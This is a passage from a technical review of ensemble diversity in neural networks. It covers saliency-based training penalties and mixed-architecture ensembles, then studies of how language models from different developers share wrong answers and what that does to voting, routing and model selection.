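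With the penalty, the members used more varied regions, and their accuracy did not fall. On CIFAR-100, the average member's error was 22.8% with the penalty and 23.1% without it, and the ensemble's error was 18.7% compared with 19.1%. Of these training penalties, this one comes closest to holding member accuracy constant. But the benefits were small. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs, and calibration did not improve. On corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.1% and calibration error fell from 4.7% to 4.0%.

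SDDE seemed to help more with detecting unfamiliar images. For ImageNet networks and images very unlike the training data, the detection score rose from 82.7 to 86.0 (guessing gives 50), but most of that gain came from a change in how Dereka and colleagues computed the score. They averaged the members' logits, the outputs before the softmax, instead of their probabilities. The ordinary ensemble reached 85.8 with the same change, so the saliency penalty accounted for only 0.2 of the 3.3 points. The benefit was clearer with handwritten digits, where detection of similar but unfamiliar images rose from 93.5 to 96.2 when both ensembles were scored the same way.

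Different saliency maps also did not guarantee different predictions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between members was 0.59 both with and without the penalty.

### Different architectures and training recipes

Developers can vary the members' architectures instead of adding a penalty to each member's loss. Zaidi and colleagues trained a pool of several hundred networks with different architectures, then built an ensemble step by step, each time adding the network from the pool that most reduced the ensemble's loss on validation data. For tests under shift, the validation images also had corruptions, but of different types from those in the test. Members of these mixed ensembles disagreed more than members of ensembles with one architecture.

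These are the percentages of images that ensembles of ten misclassified. For the ordinary ensembles, the researchers chose the single architecture by a random search that trained as many networks:

| Test images | One architecture | Varied architectures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10, most corrupted | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 33.2 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100, most corrupted | 64.3 | 61.4 |
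| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 37.5 | 37.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, most corrupted | 70.5 | 70.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the average member of the ordinary ensembles had a loss of 0.44, compared with 0.49 in the mixed ensembles. The mixed ensembles therefore gained enough from diversity to make up for their weaker members.

Mixed-architecture ensembles owed part of their advantage under shift to being chosen on corrupted validation images. In a second set of architectures, an ensemble of three copies of the architecture that did best on ordinary images misclassified 46.3% of the most corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. Choosing a single architecture on corrupted validation images instead lowered this to 37.1%, and mixing architectures lowered it further, to 33.0%. On ordinary photographs, the three copies of the best architecture had a slightly lower error than the mixed ensemble, 7.2% compared with 7.6%.

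Abe and colleagues also studied mixed ensembles, using larger and more accurate networks. They formed 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from four networks drawn at random from those with similar performance. Among ensembles with the same average member loss, the mixed ones generally did slightly better than those with a single architecture, including on shifted images. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of architecture. Yet the best ensembles consisted of the best individual networks, which made very similar predictions. When they made the networks in an ensemble gradually wider or deeper, diversity rose and then fell, but the ensemble kept improving.

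In both studies, varied architectures help when the members are about equally good. The studies differ on how much accuracy is worth giving up for diversity, probably because their networks were not equally accurate. In the main test, Zaidi and colleagues' ensembles misclassified about one in ten ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, which left far more errors for diversity to correct than there would be with the strongest networks.

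The evidence on other differences in training is thinner. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) varied settings such as the dropout rate while keeping the architecture fixed and, according to Zaidi and colleagues, found similar improvements over deep ensembles in calibration and robustness. Abe and colleagues report that published methods for raising diversity helped large networks under only a few conditions, one of which was access to other training data. This fits the earlier result that reward models made better ensembles when they differed in pretraining seeds and text samples than when they differed only in fine-tuning seeds, with about equal accuracy on familiar data.

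### Comparing ensembles at equal cost

Training can make members more diverse without making the ensemble more accurate. Dereka and colleagues also tested ADP, an earlier method that pushes apart the members' probabilities for the wrong classes. On ImageNet, it lowered the correlation between members from 0.94 to 0.81, by far the largest change of any method they tried, but raised the average member's error from 25.4% to 34.6%. The ensemble's error was 24.9%, compared with 24.8% for ordinary training, so the added diversity only offset the members' higher error.

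A fairer test compares the error or loss of the combined predictions on the same shifted inputs, for methods that use the same resources. Matching the number of members isn't enough, because penalties on the members' predictions usually require all the networks to train at once, and SDDE also has to compute saliency maps. Zaidi and colleagues trained 200 to 400 networks to select ten, and they used corrupted validation images. An ordinary ensemble should get the same computation and extra data, which might improve its members.

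Zaidi and colleagues ran one such comparison on Tiny ImageNet. They built the ordinary ensemble with the same step-by-step selection, from a pool of networks with one architecture, and a total budget of 400 trained networks. The mixed ensembles still had lower loss at that budget, and the better of the two search methods also won with only 200 networks. Varying the architecture therefore reduced loss beyond what selecting among random seeds achieved.

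Ensembles meant to estimate uncertainty should be compared by the decisions their estimates lead to. For each of 38 proteins, Jain and colleagues used their ensembles to search for DNA sequences that bind strongly to it. In each of 30 rounds, they picked ten sequences with high predicted strength or high disagreement between members, and looked up the true strengths. Ensembles trained with a reward for variance on random inputs found better sequences than an ordinary ensemble for 26 of the proteins.

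## Shared errors among language models from different developers

Language models from different companies differ in architecture, training data and training method, even without a training penalty that encourages diversity. A developer can ask several of them the same question and take a vote. These models look more diverse than copies of one network trained from different seeds, but that diversity helps the vote only if the models make different mistakes.

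### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the comparison covers only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On these, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

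A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so two models that pick a wrong option at random match with probability 1/(k − 1). That probability is 33% on HELM, where every question has four options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten, it averages 12.7%. On questions both models missed, every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

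Even unrelated models share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that 70% of the models that miss a question pick one wrong option, 20% pick another and 10% pick the third. Two unrelated models that both miss the question then match with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, compared with 1/3 if they chose at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimates the chance rate for each question from the wrong answers of the other models in a pool of 38. This baseline is better for testing whether two models are unusually alike, but it treats errors made by the whole pool as chance, and those errors do the most harm to a vote.

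Language models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer to hard questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and found 160 questions, out of roughly 12,000, that every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. Across the 160 questions, the actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

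Better models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts how often two models agree on errors from their accuracy and other features. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 74%. Having the same developer added only two points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, high accuracy added about five points, less than a shared developer (seven) or a shared architecture (eight). Goel and colleagues, whose similarity measure corrects for accuracy, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

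### What shared errors do to a vote

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge short texts. In two of the three tasks, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The table compares the models' majority vote with the best single model. It also includes the 15 models that answered questions on Colombian law and a weighted vote of 17 models on questions about images, from a study described below.

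| Task | Models | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Images, VQAv2 | 17 | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Images, GQA | 17 | 64.0% | 64.3% |

The vote was clearly worse than the best model in three rows and about equal to it in the others. This comparison somewhat understates the usefulness of voting, because finding the best model requires labelled questions and the best model can change with the task. Qwen3-32B was the best of Kohli's judges on the first set of sentence pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on the second. Without labels, someone who picked a model at random would usually have done worse than the vote.

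Kohli also simulated judges that had the real judges' error rates but voted independently. On the first set, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. The nine real judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine real judges gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time.

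Some items are harder than others, so even unrelated judges fail on the same ones. To account for this, Kohli grouped items by how much the 100 people disagreed on them. Difficulty measured this way explained 7% of the shortfall with three groups and 14% with ten. The true share may be larger, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every language model.

For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right. This is weaker evidence of the models' combined knowledge than it seems, because 15 independent guessers choosing among four options would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The models' errors were far from independent, since those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Still, when only one model is right, it may have guessed correctly by chance.

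The share of questions that every model misses sets a firm limit on the accuracy of voting, because a vote can't choose an answer that no model gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* measured this share for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so any method that picks one of their answers is at most 94.8% accurate on these problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of language models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%.

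Pairwise correlations cannot determine this limit. Suppose three models each miss four of eight questions and every pair shares two misses, so the correlations are zero. The number of questions that all three miss could then be two, one or zero. Question format also matters. In the same paper, all the models failed together on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions asked without answer options, a larger share than with multiple choice. This fits the suspicion that lucky guesses make a pool of models seem able to answer more questions than it can.

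A router picks one model for each question instead of asking them all. In principle, it could correctly answer nearly every question that at least one of the models gets right. In one paper, at least one of fifteen models was right on 96.7% of a mixed set of questions, while the best single model scored 92.3%. The paper tested four routers, and none reliably closed any of this gap. One of them, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

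### Two ways of counting effective voters

The effective number of members, derived in an earlier section, is M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between errors. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Extra judges added little because five were already equivalent to 1.96, and any number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

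Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, used a different calculation for 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, meaning groups with a common architecture and training method. Bugaud correlated the errors of every pair and split the resulting table of correlations into 17 uncorrelated components, each of which accounts for some share of the variation. The effective dimensionality, also called the participation ratio, is

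1 / (sum of the squared shares)

This measure would equal 17 if all 17 components had equal shares, and 1 if one component had everything. The largest component had a share of 58%, so the measure can be at most 1/0.58² = 2.97. The small shares of the other components lower it to 2.86.

The link between the two numbers is easier to see in another form. The participation ratio also equals

M / (1 + (M − 1) · average of ρ²)

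The only change from the earlier formula is that each correlation is squared before averaging. Squaring makes a number below 1 smaller, so for positively correlated errors the participation ratio gives a higher count. Kohli reports only the first number and Bugaud only the second, but their correlations are enough to work out both:

| Pool | Average correlation | Effective number from ρ | Participation ratio |
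|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Bugaud's 17 models | 0.55 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The vision-language models are the less diverse pool by either measure, although they appear more diverse when the published figures of 2.18 and 2.86 are compared directly.

The first number measures how much averaging reduces variance, so it is the relevant one for combining predictions. The participation ratio measures how many separate patterns the errors follow. It ignores the sign of a correlation, so it is the same for two models whose errors cancel as for two whose errors coincide. Bugaud interprets 2.86 as the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters, which is true, but 2.86 overstates the benefit of combining the models.

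### Fermi estimates

Multiple-choice questions don't show how far wrong an answer is or in which direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) avoided this problem in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* by using Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100,000 has an error of −2.

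They split each error into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its typical deviation on this question + the deviation of this one answer

Asking the same model again changes only the last part. If a model's answers to one question average 1,000 when the truth is 100,000, averaging thirty of them still leaves an error of −2 on a log10 scale. The middle part made up about 91% of the error variance in the median model, so averaging could remove little of the error. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. Had the answers been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

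Errors had a correlation of 0.59 between answers from different models and 0.91 between answers from the same model. Thirty answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones at a correlation of 0.59 and to 1.10 at 0.91. Mixing five models of similar accuracy lowered the error by 6.6% relative to teams that each used only one of the five. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of answers from the best model alone.

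All the models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. This tendency explained only about 17% of the variation between questions. After removing it, the models' typical errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. The researchers also let the models see one another's answers and revise their own. Three rounds reduced the spread within a team by 93% but left the error its members shared almost unchanged, so agreement after discussion did not indicate accuracy.

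These are fairly small models, and the best of them came within half an order of magnitude of the correct answer on only about a third of the questions. Larger models may know more of the facts needed for an estimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), another test of numerical judgement, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. That figure is hard to interpret because each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every event a probability of 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

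### Does mixing families help?

A common recommendation is to combine models from different families. It rests on the reasonable idea that models with a common origin have more errors in common, and most studies support that idea to some degree:

| Models and task | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| 17 models, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
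| 15 models, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 15 models, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 15 models judging claims, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 15 models judging claims, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 12 models, medical questions | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 |

The last row comes from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026). Its correlations are on a different scale because they are between hypothetical scores behind each right or wrong answer, and these are generally higher than correlations between the answers themselves. For the 67 models on the full set of 330 mathematics problems, the average correlation was 0.78 between scores and 0.53 between answers. The gap between same-family pairs and other pairs still looks larger here than in the other studies. Fortuna and Bertalanič, by contrast, found no clear difference between the two groups. On the Colombian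 law questions, models of similar ability gave the most similar answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A lower correlation is useful only if it makes joint errors rarer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on true and false claims with 15 models from five families. They took each model's answer from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal values whether a claim is true. They used two types of probe. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average internal values for true and for false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

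| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean probe: both accept a false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probe: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic probe: both accept a false claim | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation with both probes, but it lowered the rate of joint errors with only one of them, and by less than a percentage point.

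The joint-error formula from an earlier section explains why. The joint error rate is the overlap expected by chance plus a part due to correlation, and here each made up about half. Reducing the correlation by a quarter therefore removes only about an eighth of the joint errors, and pairing slightly less accurate models can cancel that reduction.

The comparison had this problem because two of the five families contained a single model. Those two models appeared only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the accuracy gap disappeared. The joint rate for the mass-mean probe was again 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and for the logistic probe it was 8.4% for both. With models of similar size, even the one-point gain was no longer statistically significant. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered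 far more than whether they came from the same family.

These results describe probes that read two models' internal values, and a vote among many models' answers could behave differently. Bugaud's experiments test voting more directly. Five of the 17 vision-language models belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL, and could dominate a vote. On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Giving each family a single vote raised accuracy on those questions by 26 points but lowered it by 1.5 points on an easy group that made up 48% of the test, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

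The loss came from giving weak families the same weight as strong ones. When Bugaud gave extra weight to accurate families, accuracy on VQAv2 rose by 0.5 points over an ordinary weighted vote. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on questions about text in images, because the large Qwen family was among the best at those questions. A milder correction reduced the weight of large families without making all families equal, and it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three benchmarks.

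### Choosing members by their joint errors

A developer wants to know how a model's errors overlap with those of the models already chosen, and the model's family is a proxy for this. With labelled questions, the developer can measure the overlap directly. Turkmen and colleagues did this for true-or-false questions. They built an ensemble one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers gave the most information about the correct label, given the answers of the models already in the ensemble.

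On medical questions, the method first selected two OpenAI models, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, and then one each from Qwen, Moonshot and Google. This ensemble had an average error of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for an ensemble of the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. On general-knowledge questions, the corresponding errors for ensembles of six were 14.1% and 14.9%.

A third method selected accurate models whose predictions overlapped little, without considering how their errors were related. It soon added models with accuracies of 66–67%, and its error rate on the medical questions never fell below about 17.3%. Penalising agreement favours weak models, as does ranking ensembles by raw disagreement.

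The method used 80% of the questions to estimate how the models' answers relate, and was tested on the other 20%, which came from the same source. It is unknown whether the selected ensemble would keep its advantage on a different kind of question. Larger ensembles also performed worse, because k yes-or-no answers have 2ᵏ possible patterns, and as k grows most of them become too rare to learn from.

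Tieman and Markou's selection method needs no labels from the task. They collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' responses compress together. Texts that share patterns compress to a smaller file together than separately. Length and character frequencies also affect file size, so the researchers corrected for them using the sizes they got after shuffling each response's bytes. They then picked the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible ensembles of five and tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks.

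Under majority voting, these ensembles gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for ensembles of equally accurate models. They gave 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6, and the remaining questions had no majority. Choosing members for diversity removed about a tenth of the wrong answers, although a good part of that reduction came from more questions ending without a majority. Because the prompts and benchmarks were unrelated, this is better evidence of robustness to new tasks than a result from a random split of one dataset would be.

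Another option is to keep all the models and weight their answers better. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight and a standard method for estimating each judge's error rates. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Bugaud trained a classifier to choose among the proposed answers based on how many models and model families supported each one and how accurate those models usually were. It reached 66.5% on GQA, more than two points above both the vote and the best single model, and beat the weighted vote by 0.6 to 0.7 points on the other two benchmarks.

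### Where the shared errors come from

Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so each can separately learn a false belief that is common on the web. Spiro names this as one possible cause of shared errors, along with similar training on human feedback and the similar architecture of nearly all current language models, but notes that the study could not separate their effects. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, developer, architecture, size and accuracy explained 34–61% of the variation in how often pairs of models agreed on errors. Kim and colleagues also could not isolate the effect of training data, because developers do not publish enough about it.

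Some shared errors stem from the test questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* examined the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Two asked about a document that the models had not received, and one depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data. Another had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". Others were ambiguous or depended on a disputed point of law. Different models can fail such questions for the same reason without having learned the same falsehood.

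Wrong answer keys can also create a false link between accuracy and correlated errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two models that give the true answer to all 20 will appear to make 20 identical mistakes. Those 20 are about 7% of each model's apparent errors if it has 300, but 40% if it has 50. More accurate models would then seem to share a larger fraction of their errors, even if their real mistakes were unrelated. Kim and colleagues mention the related difficulty that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose those more often.

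Wrong answer keys are unlikely to be the main cause of shared errors in every dataset. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their Fermi questions as possibly having a wrong reference answer, and removing these changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between models' errors on a set of simple statements with almost no mislabelling, and 0.24 on their noisiest dataset. If wrong labels were the main cause, the correlation should be higher on the noisiest dataset.

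Language models may also share errors because they were trained on the same model's outputs and can pick up its weaknesses. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how closely other models' responses resembled GPT-4o's. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Meta's Llama 3.1 3.63. The high scores could arise because some developers trained on OpenAI's outputs, or because developers used similar web text and had similar ideas of a good answer. The ratings also cover style, structure and content, so a high score does not show that two models make the same mistakes.

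To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect, as Eisenstein and colleagues did by varying the pretraining seeds of their reward models. Studies of finished commercial models can rule out some explanations, such as a few incorrect answer keys, but every pair they compare differs in many ways.
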